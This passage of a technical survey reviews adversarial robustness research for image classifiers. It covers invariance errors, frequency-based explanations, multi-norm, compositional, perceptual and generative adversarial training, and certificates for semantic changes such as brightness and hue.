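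A certificate can't stop a network from keeping an image's original label after a change makes people see a different digit, and it may guarantee this error. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues published a certified MNIST network that provably keeps the correct label for 87% of test images under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (60% in the introduction to the paper reporting the test). One of the researchers who ran the test also altered 50 digits by hand, and people gave a new label to 88% of those made with a limit of 0.4. The certified network agreed with people on 12% of the handmade images.

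The comparison with undefended networks is less reliable than these figures suggest. An earlier version of the work, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), reported that the undefended network agreed with people on 54% of the images with a few changed pixels and on none of the L∞ images. By those figures, L∞ training made no difference. The samples are also small, so 21% is only 21 images out of 100. And the 2020 paper's counts of 55 relabelled, 34 unchanged and 18 undecided images add up to 107, whereas the 48 relabelled images given in the 2019 paper's text would bring the total to 100. The result for the certified network is the strongest evidence here because it doesn't depend on any comparison.

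A network this insensitive can still do well on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that this is because the images never include the cases that would expose it. In MNIST, for instance, the number of pixels brighter than one half is a fairly good sign of an 8, and L∞ changes of up to 0.4 hardly affect that number because nearly every pixel starts out black or white. A network that relies on this count scores well on both accuracy and robustness, even though the count is a poor guide to whether something is an 8 in general.

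The same logical dilemma applies to photographs, but it is unclear how much harm it does at the usual budgets. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, and they suspect that CIFAR-10 defences aimed at 32/255 are already too insensitive. They chose MNIST because it was the only dataset with strongly robust networks, and predicted that the problem would appear on other datasets as defences improved. Bartoldson and colleagues later found doubtful labels on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which is early evidence for that prediction.

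Training on a larger ball can also make a network less robust to changes that do preserve the label. In Kang and colleagues' 2019 experiments, the mUAR fell at large L∞ training budgets, and the score against L2 attacks fell even more steeply, from 73.6 at a budget of 4 to 41.9 at a budget of 32.

### Coarse changes and fine ones

Another explanation concerns the pattern of a change rather than its size. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry gradual changes such as soft shadows, and high frequencies carry grain and fine detail. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) proposes that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore high frequencies and depend more on low ones. This makes the network more robust to noise but less robust to fog and loss of contrast.

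The test used CIFAR-10 images with random distortions that no attacker had optimised. The table gives accuracy averaged over five severity levels, with the drop from clean accuracy, in points, in brackets.

| Distortion | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% (28.5) | 82.8% (4.5) |
| Glass blur | 56.8% (39.5) | 80.2% (7.1) |
| Brightness | 94.9% (1.3) | 87.1% (0.2) |
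| Contrast | 82.3% (14.0) | 77.0% (10.3) |
| Fog | 90.0% (6.3) | 72.6% (14.6) |

The large gains under noise and blur fit the explanation well, but the losses fit it less well. The adversarially trained network is less accurate under all three low-frequency distortions, but it is also nine points less accurate on clean images. After adjusting for that gap, it is more sensitive than the ordinary network only to fog. However, Yin and colleagues cite an earlier test at the most severe contrast level, in which accuracy was 85.7% with ordinary training and 55.3% with adversarial training, so the average may hide a weakness to extreme changes.

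A more controlled experiment supports them. It used noise of a fixed L2 size, restricted to a chosen band of frequencies. When the noise was only in the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. With high-frequency noise, the adversarially trained network did far better.

Frequency can't be the whole explanation, though. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average frequency content as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency noise, as expected, but worse at recognising images in actual fog. Its accuracy was 90.9% in the lightest fog and 46.3% in the densest, compared with 96.1% and 74.3% for an ordinary network. Two changes with the same average frequency content can therefore affect a network very differently. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore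 high frequencies but not low ones, because most of the content of natural images is in the low ones.

The pattern may also differ between networks. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its dataset and architecture as well as on how it was trained.

This explanation plausibly applies to colour attacks too, but that is conjecture. Recolouring a car changes a large area fairly evenly, which makes much of the change low-frequency. That would help explain why adversarial training reduced the success of Bhattad and colleagues' texture attack but not of their colour attack. It doesn't explain why L∞-trained networks resist ReColorAdv, whose changes are also smooth but much smaller.

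### Do robust networks rely on colour or on shape?

If robust networks rely less on fine detail, they must use something else, possibly colour or overall shape. The frequency experiments can't distinguish the two, because a patch of colour and a broad outline are both low-frequency. Yin and colleagues trained an ordinary network on ImageNet pictures so heavily blurred that they looked like simple blobs of colour, and it still labelled more than 30% of them correctly. This shows that coarse information can be used to classify images, but not that robust networks use it.

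The attacks described earlier don't establish why robustness to small perturbations fails to carry over. L∞-trained networks mostly fail under free shifts in hue and saturation, which keep the outlines, and under small warps, which keep the colours.

Together, the studies suggest that adversarial training makes a network less dependent on fine texture, but they don't show what it relies on instead. A more direct test would compare how robust and ordinary networks classify pictures with conflicting clues, such as an object with the outline of a lemon and the colouring of a strawberry.

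### Why some protection carries over

Some protection carries over because the perturbation sets overlap. A colour map that changes no channel by more than 8/255 keeps the image inside the L∞ ball of that radius, so a network that is robust throughout the ball is also robust to that map. For larger changes, protection depends on how stable the network's predictions remain as the image moves out of the ball.

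Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, turned this idea into a bound. They split a network into a part h that computes features and a part g that turns the features into class scores. The variation of h over a perturbation set N measures how far an attacker can move the features:

V(h, N) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ].

Let S be the set used in training and T a larger set that contains it. We can bound the extra loss under T in a few steps.

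1. For each image, take the most damaging version in S and the most damaging version in T. Both are in T, so their features differ by at most the maximum in the formula.
2. If g never changes its scores by more than σ times the change in the features, the scores differ by at most σ times that maximum.
3. If the loss never changes by more than ρ times the change in the scores, the losses differ by at most ρσ times the maximum.
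4. Averaging over all images gives L_T − L_S ≤ ρσ · V(h, T), where L_T and L_S are the average worst-case losses over T and S.

A defender doesn't know T and can't measure V(h, T), so the bound is useful only if low variation over S ensures low variation over T. Dai and colleagues prove that it does when h is linear and reasonably well-behaved and S and T both consist of norm balls. They also show that there is no such guarantee when S contains only the original image, as in ordinary training. The features then have no variation over S, however much they vary elsewhere.

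In the brightness example, the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, so a perturbation in an L∞ ball of radius ε changes the score by at most ε in either direction. A brightness shift of up to 0.1 changes it by at most 0.1, which is 3.2 times the limit for a ball of radius 8/255. L∞ training therefore limits the effect of brightness, but not tightly enough to protect a margin of 0.05. A margin above 0.1 would be safe from these shifts whether or not the weights cancel out.

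For deep networks, this link has been observed but not proved. Dai and colleagues measured variation in 315 saved versions of a ResNet-18 for each of two training norms. When they enlarged the L∞ or L2 set, or added one to the other, the new variation never exceeded a fairly small multiple of the old. They did not measure this for colour changes or warps.

They tested the idea on such attacks by adding a penalty on variation within the training ball. The table shows results for an L∞-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the rows with two attacks, the attacker uses whichever works on each image.

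| Attack | L∞ training | L∞ training with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 72.9% |
| L∞ at 8/255 | 47.5% | 48.8% |
| L∞ at 8/255 or ReColorAdv | 47.5% | 48.8% |
| L∞ at 12/255 | 28.1% | 33.7% |
| L∞ at 8/255 or L2 at 1 | 24.9% | 24.4% |
| L∞ at 8/255 or StAdv warp | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Adding ReColorAdv to the L∞ attack makes no difference, so the network still correctly classified essentially every image it had classified correctly under the noise alone. Small colour changes seem to be largely a weaker version of what L∞ training already covers. But this depends on the training set being large enough. On larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, a network trained with an L2 budget of only 0.5 scored 85.0% under the attack it was trained against and 72.2% when the attacker could also recolour the images.

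Warps, by contrast, defeat nearly all the images that survive the noise. The penalty raises accuracy from 4.4% to 18.6% although the network never saw a warp in training, which is good evidence that smoother features help protection extend to other kinds of change. It also lowers clean accuracy by ten points and does not help against L2 changes in this network. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose and may predict the loss under a new attack poorly. They also kept ReColorAdv's original limits, so their results are not evidence of protection against an attacker who can turn red into green.

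## Can training or certification cover a wider range of changes?

Nothing in the min-max objective requires a norm ball. A defender who expects colour shifts or warps can add them to the perturbation set, as long as an attack can search the result, and a certificate can also cover a set other than a ball. Since 2019, researchers have trained on several norms at once, on sequences of colour and lighting changes, on a learned measure of similarity and on pictures from generative models. Each approach raises accuracy under the changes it includes. But an unrestricted attacker can pick a change that the defender never considered, so results on attacks left out of training matter more. (Input purification, which uses a generative model to clean an image before the classifier sees it, is a different kind of defence, applied at test time.)

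### Several norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh trained one network against several attacks by running each attack separately, then training on either the most damaging result or all the results. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, found both versions hard to balance. On MNIST, training on the most damaging result gave more than 40% accuracy under all the attacks together in only 10% of the settings they tried.

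Their alternative, multi steepest descent, is a single attack that can switch between norms at every step:

1. The attack computes the gradient of the loss at the current image.
2. It proposes one move for each norm. With a gradient of (4, −3, 0) and a step of size α, the L∞ move is (α, −α, 0), the L2 move is (0.8α, −0.6α, 0) and the L1 move is (α, 0, 0).
3. It returns each proposed image to the ball for its own norm.
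4. It keeps the proposal with the highest loss and continues from there.

The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. In the last column, the attacker uses whichever norm works on each image.

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
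| Separate attacks, most damaging result | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Separate attacks, all results | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Multi steepest descent leads by 6.4 points here, but it led by only about two points, 63.2% against 61.1%, when Maini and colleagues used Tramèr and Boneh's smaller budgets and only two norms. It took 50 gradient steps per image, compared with 140 in total for the separate attacks, though each of its steps needed three extra evaluations of the loss to compare the proposals.

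Maini and colleagues also ran two small tests on changes not used in training, although they saw no principled reason to expect protection against them. The first used CIFAR-10 images with random noise, blur and compression. The network trained on three norms scored 74.2%, the L∞-trained one 75.0% and the L2-trained one 82.7%. Each lost between 7 and 8 points from its clean accuracy, so adding norms made little difference to how well the network coped with these distortions.

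The second test left the L2 attack out of training on MNIST, and accuracy under an L2 attack fell by only two points. This was an easy case, because L2 changes lie between the concentrated changes that L1 favours and the spread-out ones that L∞ favours. The test also used only PGD, which had overestimated the robustness of other MNIST networks.

### Colour, lighting and rotation in sequence

None of those norm balls contains a red car turned blue. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2023), added such changes with a method that they call generalized adversarial training. Their attacker may apply six changes, one after another. In an earlier version of the work, Tsai, Hsiung and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing Adversarial Training to Composite Semantic Perturbations*, gave each change a range:

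- **Hue** may move anywhere on the colour wheel.
- **Saturation** and **contrast** may each be multiplied by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3.
- **Brightness** may rise or fall by 0.2, or about 51 grey levels.
- **Rotation** may reach 10 degrees either way.
- **L∞ noise** may reach 8/255.

Each of the first five changes has one adjustable number. The attack optimises these numbers with PGD, clipping each to its permitted range after every step.

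The order of the changes also matters. For example, two bright pixels might have values of 0.85 and 0.95. If the attack first adds 0.2 to the brightness, both are capped at the maximum of 1, and multiplying by 0.7 to reduce the contrast then makes both 0.7. If it reduces the contrast first, they end up at 0.795 and 0.865.

Six changes have 720 possible orders, too many to try for every image. Hsiung and colleagues therefore give each change a weight at each position in the sequence and arrange the weights in a square table whose rows and columns each sum to 1. At each position, the attack applies all the changes, blends the results by weight and passes the blend to the next position. The gradient of the loss on the final image with respect to the weights indicates which changes to move earlier or later. After each update, the attack rescales the table and uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard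 method for assignment problems, to turn the weights into a definite order. This search raised the attack's success rate by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet compared with random orders.

Training from scratch on these attacks was unstable, so Hsiung and colleagues started from a network already trained against L∞ attacks. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who searches for the order in which to apply the attacks.

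| Training | Clean | Five semantic changes | Five changes and L∞ noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 87.0% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| Generalized, random order | 82.3% | 66.0% | 18.8% |
| Generalized, searched order | 82.1% | 66.6% | 21.8% |

Without the noise, the L∞-trained network does much worse than the undefended one. The same happens on ImageNet, where the L∞-trained network scores 9.0% and the undefended one 20.6%. Generalized training does better than both, scoring 66.6% on CIFAR-10 and 38.9% on ImageNet. Under a hue shift alone, however, the ImageNet network with generalized training scores 51.0%, almost the same as the undefended network's 50.9%. It keeps 85% of its clean accuracy, compared with 67% for the undefended network, but its clean accuracy is 16 points lower.

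The attack may also be too weak. Hosseini and Poovendran's random search over hue and saturation reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 5.7%, yet five changes together leave this network with 44.2%. The tighter limit on saturation and the different network could explain part of the gap. Another possible reason is that ten gradient steps can get stuck at a mediocre hue, while 1,000 random trials would sample the whole colour wheel. Reported accuracy under all six changes has already dropped once, from 16.1% in the 2021 version to 3.7% two years later, for what appears to be the same L∞-trained network.

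Hsiung and colleagues argue that testing with norm-bounded attacks alone gives a biased picture. They ranked ten leading RobustBench networks by accuracy under their attack and under AutoAttack, and the rank correlation was only 0.36 or 0.38, depending on how their attack ordered its changes. But the rankings from the two versions of their attack had a correlation of only 0.16. Much of the disagreement with AutoAttack may therefore be noise among networks of similar quality.

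Every change in these tests was also in the training set, so the results provide no evidence about unforeseen attacks. The training also takes a lot of computation. The CIFAR-10 network took about 128 GPU-hours with random orders and 224 with searched ones, and the ImageNet network took about 4,600, not counting the L∞ training that came first.

### A distance that imitates perception

Perceptual adversarial training avoids listing the changes. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi define the training set as every image within a fixed distance of the original, and measure the distance with LPIPS. If φ(x) is the list of a neural network's internal activations for an image x, after rescaling each layer, the distance is

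d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

In a test of whether LPIPS agrees with human vision, people saw pairs of images for one second each and said whether the two were the same. The test used seven kinds of attack at three strengths. With AlexNet activations, an attack's average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed it. LPIPS also gives similar distances to warps, recolourings and noise that are about equally visible, whereas their Lp distances vary widely. One moderate LPIPS limit can therefore include all of these changes, while an L∞ or L2 ball would have to be very large to include them.

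An attacker cannot simply clip an image back into an LPIPS ball. The training attack instead penalises images that stray outside it, by maximising

L(f(x′), y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε),

and raises λ from 1 to 10 as the search proceeds. Some training images may still end up slightly outside the ball. Ten steps of this attack take 21 forward and 11 backward passes through the network, compared with ten of each for PGD. Calculating the distances with a separate network instead takes 31 and 21.

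The table gives results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The last column is a slower, stronger perceptual attack that Laidlaw and colleagues reserved for testing.

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | StAdv warp | ReColorAdv | Any of these four | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| The worst of the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
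| Perceptual, own activations | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet activations | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Perceptual training used none of the four named attacks, yet it matched or beat training on all four, in a quarter of the time. Both perceptual networks withstood ReColorAdv better than a network trained on ReColorAdv alone, which scored 65.0%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best perceptual network classified 32.5% of images correctly when the attacker could choose among five attacks, compared with 12.3% for L2 training. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a benchmark for defences against several attacks, classes this as defence with partial knowledge, because the attacks used in testing were not used in training.

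These are the best results on attacks left out of training among the methods discussed so far. However, the stronger perceptual attack reduced the best network's accuracy to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on the ImageNet subset, so the networks are weak even against the kind of changes they were trained on. The set is also designed to contain only changes that people would hardly notice, while an attacker who only has to preserve the label can make much larger changes.

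Hsiung and colleagues independently tested such larger changes. Under their five semantic changes, the two perceptual CIFAR-10 networks scored 17.5% and 12.2%, below both the L∞-trained network (21.3%) and the undefended one (44.2%). Perceptual training therefore did not help the network that had scored 71.0% under ReColorAdv when the attacker could use the whole colour wheel.

The learned distance is itself a neural network, so it can make errors that an attacker can exploit. *R-LPIPS* (2023) introduces a version of LPIPS designed to be harder to manipulate and uses it to limit the same perceptual attacks. A perceptually trained CIFAR-10 network withstood attacks limited by ordinary LPIPS fairly well but was highly vulnerable to attacks limited by R-LPIPS. Some of the drop may come from a difference in scale, since the same numerical limit may allow different amounts of visible change under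 the two distances. Even so, the result suggests that part of the network's robustness is specific to the distance used in training.

### Training on generated and translated images

A generative model offers another way to include changes that nobody has listed. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, used StyleGAN, a model that builds a picture from two sets of numbers. Its style variables control broad properties such as viewpoint, furniture and colour, and its noise variables control fine detail. (The method's name shortens to GAT, as does that of generalized adversarial training, but the two are unrelated.)

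The attack starts from a generated picture and changes the style or noise variables in small gradient steps until the classifier makes a mistake, without limiting how much the pixels change. For training, Poursaeed and colleagues kept only pictures that fooled the classifier within ten steps, because longer searches produced unrealistic ones. They altered a few of StyleGAN's layers at a time to get both coarse and fine changes, and trained the classifier on equal numbers of clean and altered pictures.

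The altered pictures kept their labels unusually well. Three workers labelled each of 4,800 pictures, and the majority vote matched the intended label for 99.7% of the pictures with altered noise variables and 98.7% of those with altered style variables.

The main experiment used photographs of ten kinds of scene from a dataset called LSUN. An ordinary classifier had a clean accuracy of 88.9%.

| Training | Clean | Generated images | PGD | Warp | Recolouring | Perceptual attack |
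|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| Recolouring | 88.6% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 60.7% | 1.7% |
| Perceptual | 72.4% | 18.3% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% |
| Generative | 89.5% | 78.4% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |

Generative training raised clean accuracy slightly and gave substantial protection against four attacks not used in training. Poursaeed and colleagues report average accuracies on unseen attacks of 42.1% for generative training and 36.5% for perceptual training, but the averages cover different sets of attacks because each excludes the one its method trained on. Of the three attacks that neither method trained on, the two methods are nearly equal under PGD and warps, and generative training leads by about ten points under recolouring. Its clearest advantage is clean accuracy, which is 17 points higher than with perceptual training.

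Poursaeed and colleagues attribute the gain in clean accuracy to the realism of the generated images. As evidence, they report that clean accuracy fell by 1.1 to 1.4 points on three simple datasets when they trained classifiers on images from Yang Song and colleagues' 2018 attack, which look less natural.

The method needs a generator that covers the range of images the classifier handles. LSUN scenes suit it because StyleGAN models already existed for them. But a generator trained on photographs of bedrooms will rarely produce a bright green bedroom, so the classifier will rarely train on one. Poursaeed and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network that scored 76.4% on generated images, but they tested it only on the kind of attack used in training.

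Model-based training, described in a chapter of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), is aimed more at natural variation than at attackers. A model of variation takes an image and a setting and produces a changed version, such as the same street with more snow. The perturbation set is every version the model can make from an image. The defender can then train on the most harmful setting, as in ordinary adversarial training. The variation model can be learned from data, so the defender doesn't need to write a formula for snow. Robey also tests whether a model learned on one dataset can be reused on another. But this training can protect the classifier only against the variation found in the variation model's own training data, and an attacker can choose a different kind of change.

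### A certificate for brightness

None of these training methods proves that a model is robust to the changes it covers. Such a proof is possible when only a few numbers control the change. The certificate then covers a range of those numbers, such as every brightness shift between −0.2 and 0.2, instead of a ball of images.

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (2019) describes Semantify-NN, a tool that places extra layers in front of the classifier. These layers take the setting of a change, such as the angle of a rotation, and compute the altered image, which the classifier then labels. Together they form one larger network with a very small input, so existing verification methods for norm balls can run on the setting. The paper covers hue, saturation, lightness, brightness, contrast and rotation.

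The two-input network from the section on certificates shows the benefit. Its hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5). Its score is h₂ − h₁ − 0.05, and a positive score means "dog". The image is (0.5, 0.5), and a brightness shift adds the same amount t, between −0.2 and 0.2, to both inputs.

1. The difference x₁ − x₂ is (0.5 + t) − (0.5 + t) = 0, so h₁ is always zero.
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is 0.5 + 2t, so h₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.9.
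3. The score is at least 0.1 − 0 − 0.05 = 0.05, so the label is "dog" for every shift in the range.

Neither IBP nor CROWN-IBP could certify the ball of radius 0.2 around this image. The same calculation proves that the label stays the same under any darkening of less than 0.225 and any brightening up to 0.5, where both inputs reach white. A ball of radius 0.5 cannot be certified, because it includes a black image, which the network labels "cat".

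The verifier has to account for both inputs depending on the same t. If plain IBP processes the brightness layer by itself, it gives each input a separate range and loses this dependence, so it can certify only shifts below 0.1125, the same limit as before. Merging the brightness layer with the classifier's first layer avoids this, and so does the slower CROWN method, which traces the bounds at every layer back to t.

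Hue needs more than one linear layer, but a small number of ReLUs can reproduce it exactly, because each colour channel follows straight lines with a few bends. For example, as a red pixel (200, 50, 50) moves towards yellow, its green value rises steadily from 50 to 200 while red and blue stay fixed. Its red value then falls as the pixel moves on towards green.

Rotation is harder, because each pixel's new value depends on the angle in a complicated way. In 2019, Mislav Balunović and colleagues addressed this with DeepG, which bounds each pixel's value, as a function of the angle, between two straight lines. It estimates the lines from a sample of angles, works out how far off they could be between the sampled angles, and moves them apart by that amount. The pixel's value then stays between the lines for every angle in the range, and a verifier can carry these bounds through the network.

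A verifier can often tighten its bounds by splitting the range of settings into short pieces and certifying each one. With 100 pieces per setting, this takes 100 runs for brightness alone and 10,000 for hue and saturation together. Six settings would take a trillion runs, and ReColorAdv's colour map has up to 49,152 numbers. Splitting therefore suits simple changes such as hue shifts, but not flexible recolourings, let alone changes made by a diffusion model.

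### Smoothing over settings

*TSS* (2020) adapts randomized smoothing for the same purpose. The defender applies the transformation at random settings, instead of adding noise to each pixel, and takes the most common label. To certify resistance to blur, for example, the defender would blur the image by random amounts.

For brightness, the defender adds the same random number u, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel. An attacker's shift of t followed by a random shift of u is the same as one shift of t + u, so the radius formula for pixel noise, R = σΦ⁻¹(p), also applies to brightness. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, R is 0.23, or about 59 grey levels. Pixel noise strong enough to cover a shift of even ten levels would obscure the picture, but a random change in brightness leaves the objects easy to see, so the classifier can remain accurate.

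This argument requires that the shifts add up exactly, which clipping can prevent. Brightening a pixel of 0.9 by 0.2 gives 1.0 after clipping, and then darkening it by 0.2 gives 0.8 instead of the original 0.9. Rotations do not add up exactly either, because each one requires interpolating between pixels. *TSS* therefore uses a separate procedure for such transformations.

### Certified perceptual distances

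A certificate can also protect the measurement of similarity. Suppose that a network computes features φ that never move further than the image itself does, so that ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ ≤ ‖x − x′‖₂ for any two images. Such a network is called 1-Lipschitz. If an attacker adds δ to an image z, the triangle inequality limits the effect on its distance from another image x:

|d(x, z + δ) − d(x, z)| ≤ ‖φ(z + δ) − φ(z)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂.

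LipSim, a perceptual distance published in 2023, builds on 1-Lipschitz networks so that changing a picture can shift the measured distance by no more than the L2 norm of the change. If two pictures are 0.4 apart, an attacker who changes one of them by an L2 norm of 0.1 can only bring the distance to between 0.3 and 0.5. LPIPS has no comparable guarantee.

This partly addresses the worry about attacks on learned distances, but it protects the distance measurement, not a classifier's label. It also limits the attacker with an L2 norm, which helps little against recolouring. A stable distance can still differ from human judgements of similarity. No theorem about a network can rule that out, so the evidence has to come from experiments with people.

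### Lost accuracy and remaining gaps

Defenders who can name the likely changes have a strong case for training on them. Adding colour, lighting and rotation to L∞ training reduced clean accuracy fairly little, despite the common objection that each addition makes the network worse at its ordinary job. The CIFAR-10 network with generalized training lost 13.1 points of clean accuracy compared with the undefended one, but 8.2 of those points came from the earlier L∞ training. On ImageNet, L∞ training accounts for 13.7 of the 16.1 points lost. Perceptual training reduces clean accuracy more, by between 12 and 23 points on CIFAR-10, while generative training does not reduce it but gives up some resistance to pixel noise.

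A more serious problem is that training doesn't cover every change an attacker could make. Perceptual and generative training partly solve this, since both protect against attacks that nobody had listed. But perceptual training leaves out visible changes, and generative training leaves out images that the generator can't produce. An attacker who knows which method the defender used therefore knows roughly which kinds of attack it doesn't cover.

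A network that is certified against two changes separately can still fail when they are combined. The two-input network keeps the label "dog" under any brightness shift between −0.2 and 0.2 alone, or any pixel noise of up to 0.03 alone. Suppose an attacker darkens the image by 0.2, to (0.3, 0.3), then adds 0.03 to one input and subtracts 0.03 from the other. The result is (0.33, 0.27), where h₁ is 0.06 and h₂ is 0.1. The score is −0.01, and the label becomes "cat". Both certificates are correct, but neither covers the combination. A certificate that also allowed for noise of 0.03 could cover darkening only up to 0.195.
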